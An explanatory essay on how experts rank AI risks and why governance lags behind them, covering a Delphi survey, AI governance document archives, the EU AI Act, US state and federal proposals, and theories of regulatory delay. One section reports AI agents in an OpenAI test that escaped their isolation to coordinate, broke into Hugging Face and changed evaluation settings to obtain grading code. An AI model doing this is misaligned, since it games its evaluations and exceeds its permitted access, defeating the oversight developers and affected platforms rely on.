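Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries to rate the risks on the list. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 experts completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5).

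A catastrophe in this study means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The experts first assumed business as usual, with no new safeguards specific to AI, and then assumed that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

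| Risk | What it covers | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that can deceive, hack, design weapons or copy itself, whether or not anyone means harm | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Races in which companies or states release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to make weapons or malware, or to cause mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
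| Power centralization | AI concentrating power and wealth in a few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | AI spreading falsehoods that nobody intended | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, but their 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from 17 to 26 percent for dangerous capabilities and from 9 to 18 percent for false information.

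Each risk also had a different panel, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who study a danger may have chosen it because it worries them, which would raise its score. One question avoided this problem by asking every expert to pick the three risks that concerned them most from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 27 percent of experts, and power centralization second, picked by 24 percent. Dangerous capabilities also made the top five, but competitive dynamics and false information did not. The case for ranking a risk among the gravest is therefore strongest for weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and dangerous capabilities.

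The probabilities are easy to misread. The experts gave a single probability to cover a loss of $100 billion and a million deaths, although the loss is far more likely and equals only about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues had originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when a trial of the survey showed that some of the risks already did more damage than that every year. Vasco Grilo, commenting on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the study, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of AI alone. If cybercrime would cost $100 billion with or without AI, a high probability shows that criminals will use AI but gives little indication of how much harm AI will add.

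Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates into a chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, which would be 85 percent or more if the risks were independent. They didn't ask for an overall probability, and the catastrophes would probably tend to occur together. They also note that specialists usually give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do. The ranking is more useful here than the percentages, since a panel that exaggerates every risk can still put the risks in roughly the right order.

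The experts expected mitigation to make every risk less severe, but they still gave all 24 at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). The question did not specify any future safeguards, so each expert had to imagine some. Optimistic experts may have assumed a strong licensing system rather than a few more voluntary promises.

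The experts also rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but gave the public only minimal to moderate responsibility for dealing with most of them. They put the main responsibility on the developers of general-purpose models and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought developers were less vulnerable than the public, because developers mostly risk lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations.

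This separation is normal in dangerous industries. Airline passengers, for example, can't inspect the engines. Saeri and colleagues point out that aviation compensates with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which are new or missing for AI. Without such rules, a developer has less reason to pay for precautions when it bears little of the harm and its rivals are moving quickly.

### How much do governance documents cover?

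The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University keeps AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents. CSET and researchers from MIT used a language model to score how well each document covers each of the 24 risks. A document gets "minimal coverage" for a brief mention of a risk and "good coverage" for explicit measures against it, which usually take at least a paragraph. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports a total of over 1,000 documents.

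According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the best-covered risks are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered are harm to AI systems themselves, risks from interactions between AI agents, the devaluation of human work, centralization of power and environmental harm.

Power centralization is therefore one of the five gravest risks and one of the five least covered, but it is the only risk on both lists. Two lists of five drawn at random from the 24 risks would also share about one on average, so the overlap is not evidence that graver risks generally get less coverage.

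*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for individual risks, which allow a finer comparison. It covers the 684 US federal documents in the archive that last had major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows the counts for the five gravest risks and six others.

| Risk | Among the five gravest? | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage | Rank by mentions, out of 24 |
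|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | No | 332 | 73 | 1 |
| Unreliable performance | No | 261 | 71 | 3 |
| Competitive dynamics | Yes | 251 | 41 | 4 |
| Dangerous capabilities | Yes | 123 | 40 | 9 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 | 10 or 7 |
| False information | Yes | 91 | 25 | 11 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | No | 38 | 10 | 17 to 19 (tied) |
| Environmental harm | No | 38 | 2 | 17 to 19 (tied) |
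| Inequality and unemployment | No | 36 | 7 | 20 |
| Power centralization | Yes | 21 | 1 | 21 |
| Multi-agent risks | No | 9 | 1 | 23 |

The "weapons and cyberattacks" category has two possible values because Hung and colleagues swap its description with the one for fraud. The mix-up does not affect the conclusion.

The five gravest risks get slightly more attention than a typical risk. Their average rank for coverage is 10 or 11, compared with about 12.5 if coverage were unrelated to how grave a risk is. Counting only good coverage, their average rank is about 12, almost exactly what chance would give. Among these five, the graver risks do not consistently get more or less attention. The rank correlation between their chances of catastrophe and their mentions is only 0.1 or 0.2, and five cases are too few to establish a relation.

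The pattern looks a little stronger for the five risks that stayed above a 10 percent chance of catastrophe even with mitigation. Their average rank is 15 or 16, because environmental harm and inequality replace competitive dynamics and false information. But five risks picked at random would have an average rank this bad or worse about one time in six.

The risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones also supports the claim. Experts gave it about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, higher than for false information, but only 38 federal documents mention it and ten cover it well. The coverage of dangerous capabilities is evidence against the claim, since 123 documents mention them, far more than the 38 that mention toxic content, a much more familiar problem.

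Coverage is more closely related to the type of risk than to its gravity. The documents concentrate on faults in AI systems that an engineer or auditor could look for, such as a security hole or a biased result. They cover changes to society much less, including who gains power, who loses work and how much electricity data centres use. Hung and colleagues suggest that gaps tend to appear where harm is complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible for it. No single office is in charge of how much power AI gives to a handful of companies, whereas a ministry can tell a supplier to fix a security flaw.

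### Why a count of documents can mislead

The archive leaves out most laws that affect AI without being written for it. This matters a great deal for power centralization, because competition law limits what dominant companies can do in any industry. Tax and labour law affect inequality, and environmental permits affect data centres. Lawmakers may have written little about these risks in AI documents because they expected older laws to cover them. A count of AI documents doesn't show whether those older laws are strong enough.

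Finance shows how large this error could be. In the Delphi study, the typical expert rated finance and insurance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. Yet only 20 percent of the federal documents that cover fraud also mention the sector. Banks face some of the heaviest regulation in the American economy, but anyone relying on the archive alone would think finance was one of its least governed parts. Hung and colleagues accept this, though they think AI may bring problems to finance that the general rules don't fully address.

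The collection also consists mostly of English-language documents from the US federal government, and it includes many proposals. Its totals count a bill that died in committee the same as a major executive order. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the video channel learnbydoingwithsteven's summary of the project's April 2026 update, reports that most of the documents are classed as binding law, but only 44 percent of those are in force, while 43 percent are defunct and 12 percent are still proposals.

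The language model makes mistakes as well. In the pilot, according to CSET, researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the full archive. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to report coverage where a document merely uses the language of governance. An earlier version of its page, *AI Governance Map*, said that the model misinterpreted "governance failure" so badly that nobody should rely on the result for that risk. The researchers have since revised the model's instructions, and a systematic validation is still under way.

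The ranking would hold if the model overstated coverage of every risk equally, but it probably overstates some more than others. The competitive dynamics category, for example, covers races that lead people to release unsafe AI. A bill that urges America to win the race against China mentions competition without treating it as a danger, but the model could count it anyway. Such errors might explain part of the category's high rank, which is the strongest single piece of evidence against the claim. Only 16 percent of the documents that mention competitive dynamics give it good coverage.

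For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it cover it well, and even good coverage does not prove enforcement.

### What 24 countries can do

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examines governance arrangements rather than texts. It uses public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI, excluding military AI. It scores 22 indicators under six dimensions, including institutions and organisation, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, and accountability. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Most of the writers work at Chinese institutions, and some also produced the AGILE Index.

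Most of the countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, but worse on evaluation, verification and accountability. A country can set up an AI office or committee fairly quickly, but checking a company's safety tests requires engineers and access to the company's systems. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries, or seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment, including limits on what an AI system is allowed to do. The share was equally low for reporting incidents and near misses, and for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI.

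The assessment sorts risks into five groups. Three have already caused considerable harm: misuse and crime, damage to the reliability of information, and failures of critical systems. Structural effects on society, such as those on jobs and education, are building up slowly. Catastrophic and existential risks, which mainly involve loss of control over AI and the spread of dangerous capabilities, could do the most damage, but researchers do not yet understand well what would trigger them.

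Some of the gravest risks in the Delphi study belong to groups that are already doing harm. The risk from weapons and cyberattacks falls mostly under misuse, and the risk from false information falls mostly under reliability of information. The conference calls those groups the most pressing at present, while the Delphi experts judged harm over five years. The conference and the experts can therefore rank a risk differently even when they agree on the facts.

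The conference did not score governance separately for each group, but its advice allows a rough comparison. For harm that could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting limits in advance, and keeping the ability to shut a system down. Few of the countries have stable arrangements for controlling deployment, so most are poorly prepared for the gravest risks. Incident reporting is just as rare, and it matters most for frequent harms like fraud, where one company's experience can warn others, so weak governance affects everyday risks as well as extreme ones.

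Many of the 24 countries also have no company that builds frontier models. Such a country can restrict how people use a foreign model within its borders, but it can't make the developer test the model before release unless the developer wants access to its market. For the gravest risks, the actions of the United States, China and the European Union matter far more than the number of countries with good arrangements.

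### One person's scores

Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tried to measure the strength of AI governance as well as its coverage. Franklin scored 21 instruments on 29 kinds of risk. The instruments include the EU AI Act, American technical guidance, international declarations and AI companies' safety policies. An instrument gets 0 if it doesn't mention a risk, 1 if it only mentions it, 2 if it contains specific measures, and 3 if it also has a way to enforce them, such as audits, penalties or an oversight body. The average score was 0.64 out of 3.

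The scores are one person's judgement, though Franklin published the reasons and the passages behind them. They go against the claim that the gravest risks have the weakest governance. Keeping AI aligned with human aims and under control had the highest average score of the eight broad categories, at 1.04. Security and conflict scored 0.73, long-term or existential risks 0.67, effects on people and society 0.35, and economic risks 0.30. Franklin concludes that governance follows what institutions can already do rather than the size of the risk. AI companies know how to run safety tests, so their policies include many of them.

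Broad categories can hide serious gaps. Franklin lists 11 specific subjects that almost none of the instruments address, including monitoring for deceptive AI and coordination in a crisis. The alignment and control category can have the best average and still lack rules for one of its worst problems.

Much of the governance of extreme risks is also voluntary. Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control and 2.3 on security and conflict, and Google DeepMind's scored about the same. The EU AI Act, which is binding, scored only 1.3 and 0.5. Anthropic's policy scored 0.3 on economic risks, and DeepMind's scored zero. Franklin thinks a company is unlikely to write rules against its own dominance of the market. If that is right, relying on even well-intentioned companies to govern themselves would leave power centralization unaddressed.

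No company policy scored 3 on anything, because a company can change its own policy. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2026 report in *Time* that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. Only 2 percent of the scores for whole categories reached 3, and nearly all of those were for two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

An average across instruments is a poor measure of protection, though. If one law controlled a risk perfectly and the other 20 instruments ignored it, the average would be 0.14, while 21 vague declarations would score 1. The average mostly shows how many instruments deal with a risk. A better measure of how well people are protected is the strongest instrument that applies to them, and whether anyone enforces it.

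### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act has the strongest binding rules on frontier AI outside China. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose models on the European market have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

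Rules on more familiar harms have moved more slowly. The Act's strict requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to apply from August 2026. AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026) lists a proposal to delay them until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Negotiators failed to agree in April, but on 7 May they reached a deal that relaxed the timetable, as *Daily Briefing* (2026) noted. Europe therefore has enforceable rules on dangerous capabilities before it has most of its rules on biased hiring software, the opposite of what we would expect if the gravest risks had the weakest governance.

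In the United States, the binding rules on frontier AI come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The act defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than the Delphi study does, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computers.

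New York has adopted a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (Simmons & Simmons, *AI View*, April 2026). The law's main duties take effect in January 2027. Both states rely mostly on disclosure and let developers decide whether their own models are safe enough to release.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the news site Transformer on 4 December, describes three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

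| Proposal | Sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for a model's unintended actions against others |

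The power to block a model would change American governance more than publishing many additional documents that mention dangerous capabilities. Congress has not passed any of these three proposals, so for now they show what some members want and impose no new requirements on developers. All three also concentrate on dangerous models, so even if one passed, the governance of power centralization would still depend largely on competition law.

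### Did the Hugging Face break-in change the rules?

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, although each agent was supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers.

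By OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July, building on the work of other agents. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private code for grading it.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The incident combined several of the risks on the list, though it fell far short of a catastrophe by the Delphi study's definition. The agents had a dangerous capability, used it in a way their developer did not intend, and worked together when they were supposed to be separate. Before the break-in, nine of the 684 federal documents mentioned multi-agent risks, and only one covered them well.

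No federal law had followed by early December, nearly five months later. The clearest legal response has been a lawsuit under existing law, which California filed against OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). All three federal proposals were before Congress by December, but that does not show that the break-in led to them. Better evidence of a link would be a sponsor who changed position after July or a clause added in response to the break-in.

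A requirement for approval before release, like the one in the MONITOR Act, does not by itself make testing safe, and the break-in happened during a test. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act fits the incident better, since Hugging Face was an outsider harmed by actions OpenAI did not intend. Evaluators inside the company might also have noticed the message board, though OpenAI's own staff had the same opportunity.

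California's reporting rule, as legislators passed it in 2025, treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if the loss causes death or injury. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only where the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could argue that a break-in with no injuries falls outside both clauses. Airlines and regulators learn a great deal from near misses, and a rule that applies only after an injury would leave out many of the warnings that AI developers get.

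The lawsuit could still change what developers have to do. If California wins, a court will have held one company responsible for failing to isolate its agents better, so others will have reason to improve their own isolation even if Congress does nothing. If California loses because existing law does not cover the harm, legislators will know more precisely what a new law must add.

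## Why do rules arrive later than the technology?

Nearly five months after the Hugging Face break-in, Congress had passed no law in response. Rules arrive late even for technologies that barely change, so the usual explanation, that AI changes within months while legislation takes years, cannot account for every delay. The best-known theory of the problem does not depend on speed.

### Too early to know, too late to change

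David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people could still control a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. He continued that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

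The dilemma combines an information problem with a power problem. The information problem is that people don't know what the technology will do once it is widely used. The power problem is that users and the industries that serve them come to depend on the technology, so changing it becomes expensive even when everyone knows about the harm.

Researchers at General Motors found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923. Doctors already knew lead was a poison, and five workers died at a New Jersey plant in 1924 while making the additive. But nobody had measured what small amounts in exhaust fumes would do to the public. By the time researchers had good evidence, carmakers had designed engines around the fuel, which made it harder to remove. The United States began to phase it out in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in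 1996, 73 years after the first sale.

Better research in the 1920s would have helped with the information problem, but by the 1970s the cars were already on the road and research could not replace them. Collingridge's remedies therefore include ways to keep a technology changeable. Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected many of these, even though they constantly cite the dilemma. The remedies include keeping alternatives available, so that a society does not rely on a single technology, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones. A country with hundreds of small power stations can abandon a bad design more cheaply than one that gets half its electricity from three plants.

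Genus and Stirling also point out that experience with similar decisions can prevent big mistakes when little is known about the new technology. Regulators in 1923 had some such experience, since the International Labour Organization had adopted a convention restricting lead in paint two years earlier.

### Two speeds

The pacing problem, unlike the Collingridge dilemma, is about speed. The writer Larry Downes offered an early version in 2009, arguing that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally (recounted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). He mostly welcomed the resulting gap.

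The law professor Gary Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that legal institutions are also becoming slower. Legislatures take up only a few of the issues before them, often after a crisis, and may not return to a subject for decades. American agencies have to do more and more analysis before they issue a rule, or a court may strike it down. Scholars call the result "ossification". Courts follow precedent, and a single case can take years. When an appeals court ruled in 2001 on Microsoft's alleged abuse of its market power, the conduct was six years old and the software was already obsolete. Marchant expects some technologies to fall under outdated rules and others to have no meaningful oversight.

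In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Andrew Askland writes that rules on information technology often address a "snapshot" of something that is moving away from them. Suppose a rule takes 36 months to prepare and a company replaces its product every 6 months. Officials write the rule with the first version in mind, and it takes effect six generations later. If it regulates a feature that the company dropped in the fourth version, it may control nothing.

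The content of the rule matters as much as the number of generations of the technology. A ban on hiring software that discriminates against women applies to the seventh version as well as the first, but a rule that prescribes a test for one kind of software may not apply to later versions.

Rules can also become outdated through poor drafting. When Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it imposed tougher duties on states the further they exceeded the existing ozone limit of 0.12 parts per million, averaged over an hour. But the law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the scale of duties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and revision followed. Marchant blames Congress for not anticipating a change that its own law made likely.

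The evidence that technology is accelerating is also less decisive than it sounds. Marchant cites patent applications, which grew by an average of 4.7 percent a year worldwide between 1995 and 2005. That growth is exponential, but at that rate applications take about 15 years to double. More patents do not necessarily mean more dangers to govern, and a computer chip can become twice as fast without requiring a new law. Marchant also acknowledges that researchers dispute the extent and causes of legal ossification, and calls the examples of law falling behind "anecdotal".

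### Where the time goes

The 36 months in the illustration are the combined length of stages that can be slow for different reasons. The table gives a real example of each.

| Stage | Example of delay |
|---|---|
| Noticing an effect | Robots take over moving goods in a warehouse while people still pick and pack, so job figures do not change |
| Agreeing that it matters | States disagree about whether autonomous weapons need binding rules |
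| Drafting | An international standard on AI risk management took four to five years |
| Adopting | The EU AI Act took more than three years from proposal to signature |
| Building the agency | EU countries were late in setting up authorities to supervise high-risk AI |
| Enforcing | The Microsoft ruling came six years after the conduct |

The warehouse example comes from *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, which separates the time institutions need to see a change from the time they need to act on it. Observational lag lasts until institutions can reliably see how robots are used and how they affect work. Officials could measure it by how often companies report, how old the reports are, and what share of robots they cover. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a real response, such as a formal review or a new legal duty, but not a public statement or early consultation.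 The paper adds a distributive lag, the time before help reaches workers or regions that have lost out.

A government can respond quickly to the problems it sees and still be far behind a technology because it doesn't see the rest. If reports cover only a tenth of the robots in use, an agency can answer every report within a week and still miss any problems with the other nine-tenths. More inspectors would help little until the reporting improves. Chatham House's *Can global technology governance anticipate the future?* (2021) describes a similar difficulty with digital platforms, where officials often lack the technical knowledge and access to see how a company's algorithms work.

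In other cases, rules arrive late even though the problem is widely recognized. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a count of more than 150 AI bills proposed in the 2023–2024 Congress. Members were plainly aware of AI, and the delay was in passing laws.

Written standards can be slow to arrive even when companies want them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the risk management standard won praise. But Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thought a timeline of four to five years was far too long.

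### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The Act came into force in August 2024, but under Article 113, as first adopted, most of its duties would start on 2 August 2026. Some parts would start earlier, and the rules for AI built into certain regulated products would start a year later.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk AI. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have started to apply. The table combines the law's dates with those in the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

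| Date | What starts to apply | Time since the proposal | Original date, if postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI | 3 years 9 months | |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months | |
| August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and fines for developers of general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months | |
| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 6 years 3 months | |
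| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 6 years 7 months | August 2026 |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products with their own safety laws | 7 years 3 months | August 2027 |
| August 2030 | Rules for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 9 years 3 months | |
| December 2030 | Rules for AI in the EU's large existing border and security databases | 9 years 8 months | |

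EU legislators gave two main reasons for the postponement: the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. They did not argue that AI had changed too fast. Most of the time was therefore lost in drafting standards and setting up agencies after the EU had adopted the law.

The same amending law bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, where the provider intends this or fails to take reasonable precautions. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, less than five months after legislators signed the law. The duties that depend on dozens of pages of technical standards start a year later. Officials can probably apply a ban sooner than duties like these, and few people would publicly defend the banned systems.

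A new product can also lengthen the drafting stage by forcing legislators to reopen a text. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made them one of the main subjects of dispute. Even so, the duties began to apply in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared.

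Frequent redesign can even bring a product under a rule sooner. High-risk systems already on the European market when the rules start are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The European Union has clarified that companies can keep selling new units of an unchanged model. Such a model could therefore stay exempt for fifteen years, but a product redesigned every six months will probably lose the exemption quickly.

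### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets with little or no human control. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and booby traps. In November 2013 its members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Experts first met in 2014, and a more formal group began work in 2017.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years, countries at UN talks on AI weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a watered-down mandate. By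 the standard in the paper on embodied AI, the delay continues because no state has a new duty.

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" and that diplomats are very slow. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules that could limit machines' ability to kill without human control.

The countries that wanted binding rules had time to draft them, but most of that time went on the second stage, agreeing that the problem calls for binding rules. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), about 100 countries supported such rules, and large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one determined opponent can stop an agreement.

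Diplomats can negotiate a treaty quickly when they do not need every country to agree. Members of the same convention failed to agree on a full ban on anti-personnel landmines in 1996. Canada then invited willing states to write a separate treaty, and 122 of them signed it about 14 months later, in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might come sooner than one that requires consensus, but it would not bind the countries most able to build the weapons.

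The pace of the technology still makes the delay in Geneva more harmful. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet in large numbers. If armies come to rely on these drones before 2028, they will have more to give up. This is Collingridge's power problem, which gets worse with each year of talks, whatever is prolonging them.

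### Does existing law already apply?

The idea of law racing to catch up can suggest that a new technology starts out with no law at all. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses has long argued for a more careful account. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, gives examples of new technology meeting old law: online shopping and contract law, organ transplants and property law, computer hacking and criminal law. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she separates four kinds of legal problem that technological change can cause:

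- People may need a special rule for something new.
- They may not know how an existing rule applies to it.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little.
- A rule may have become obsolete.

Only the first of these resembles a legal void, and even then general law, such as the law on negligence or fraud, usually still applies. For example, laws on hacking and negligence already exist, but it is unclear how they apply when AI agents break into a company's computers without a human telling them to.

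Dickinson goes further and argues that the general law of injury, contract and crime can deal with most new technology, and that special rules are often brittle. Legislators have to guess how the technology will develop, and large companies help write the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson shares Marchant's worry about ossification, but while Marchant wants faster, more adaptable rulemaking, Dickinson wants fewer technology-specific rules, because an agency that struggles to update them will leave the bad ones in place.

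Two lawsuits filed in November 2026 test how far existing law can go. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in came four months after the attack, far sooner than any new statute. In the other case, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, asking a court to block further development of the most advanced models before a catastrophe occurs (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

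A court can act before the worst harm happens. California's unfair competition law lets judges order a company to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. A lawsuit can also force companies to hand over internal documents, which may help outsiders notice a danger earlier. The prospect of paying damages also gives a company a reason to take precautions.

The obstacles are large, though. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they have already lost money or property because of the practice, so a possible future disaster does not count. California's Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna that the staff time an organisation spends responding to a company's conduct can count as a loss, so an organisation may be able to sue on that basis. Even then, it would have to persuade a judge that developing advanced AI is unlawful or unfair, when legislators have chosen to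 regulate it rather than ban it.

In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it from starting because they feared it could destroy the Earth. As Marchant recounts, the court refused to order a delay, and a spokesperson said that a decision on the merits could take several years. The opponents were wrong about the danger, but if they had been right, the ruling would have come too late.

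Damages also give a company too little reason to be careful when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause. If an accident could cost $100 billion but the company responsible could pay only $20 billion, the company risks losing only a fifth of what it might cost others. A court order also binds only the parties to the case, and judges have no engineers to check a company's models every month. Lawsuits work best for harms that are common enough to produce victims and small enough for someone to pay for. For rarer and larger harms, they can only supplement inspection.

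The argument that existing law is enough also appears in the talks on autonomous weapons, where Russia has long made it. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever weapon a soldier uses. But this general duty leaves open how much control a human must keep over each attack, which is the main thing supporters of a treaty want to settle.

### Slow technologies have gaps too

Many rules for slow technologies also fail to catch up, which suggests that speed is not the main cause of governance gaps. The Delaney Clause, for example, a 1958 amendment to American food law, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Legislators thought that such substances were rare. Scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contained traces of possible carcinogens.

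Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts ruled that only Congress could change the clause. Congress did so in 1996, 38 years after passing it, but only for pesticide residues. The Food and Drug Administration still relied on the clause when it banned a red food dye in January 2025. Marchant uses the case to show that law responds too slowly to science. The case also shows that a rule can stay out of date for decades even when the products change little and everyone involved knows about the problem.

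The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has never had inspectors. Solar geoengineering still has no institution to govern it, half a century after Budyko proposed it. Officials had time to write rules in both cases, so the speed of the technology doesn't explain either gap. Biology has advanced quickly in recent years, but the treaty lacked inspectors long before then.

In the example of the 36-month rule, the speed of technological change determines how many generations of a product appear during the delay, but it does not explain why the delay lasts 36 months instead of 12. Even a product that never changed would go without a rule for that time. Technology can lengthen the delay somewhat by confusing officials or forcing them to redraft, but the long delays described here came mostly from disagreement, institutions that arrived late, and legislators who left a known problem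 alone.

A proper test of the speed explanation would record when each stage began and ended for a large sample of fast and slow technologies, then check whether the fast ones had longer delays. Few researchers seem to have attempted this. Most writing on the pacing problem relies on chosen examples, and the paper on embodied AI proposes ways to time the lags but reports no measurements. The United States took 73 years to ban leaded petrol for road vehicles, while the EU had binding duties for general-purpose AI models less than three years after ChatGPT. If speed explained the delays, we would expect the reverse. A handful of cases from different countries and periods cannot establish a general rule, but the slow ones show that a governance gap can last for decades even when the technology is not moving fast.

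## Why does the prospect of great harm not bring strong institutions?

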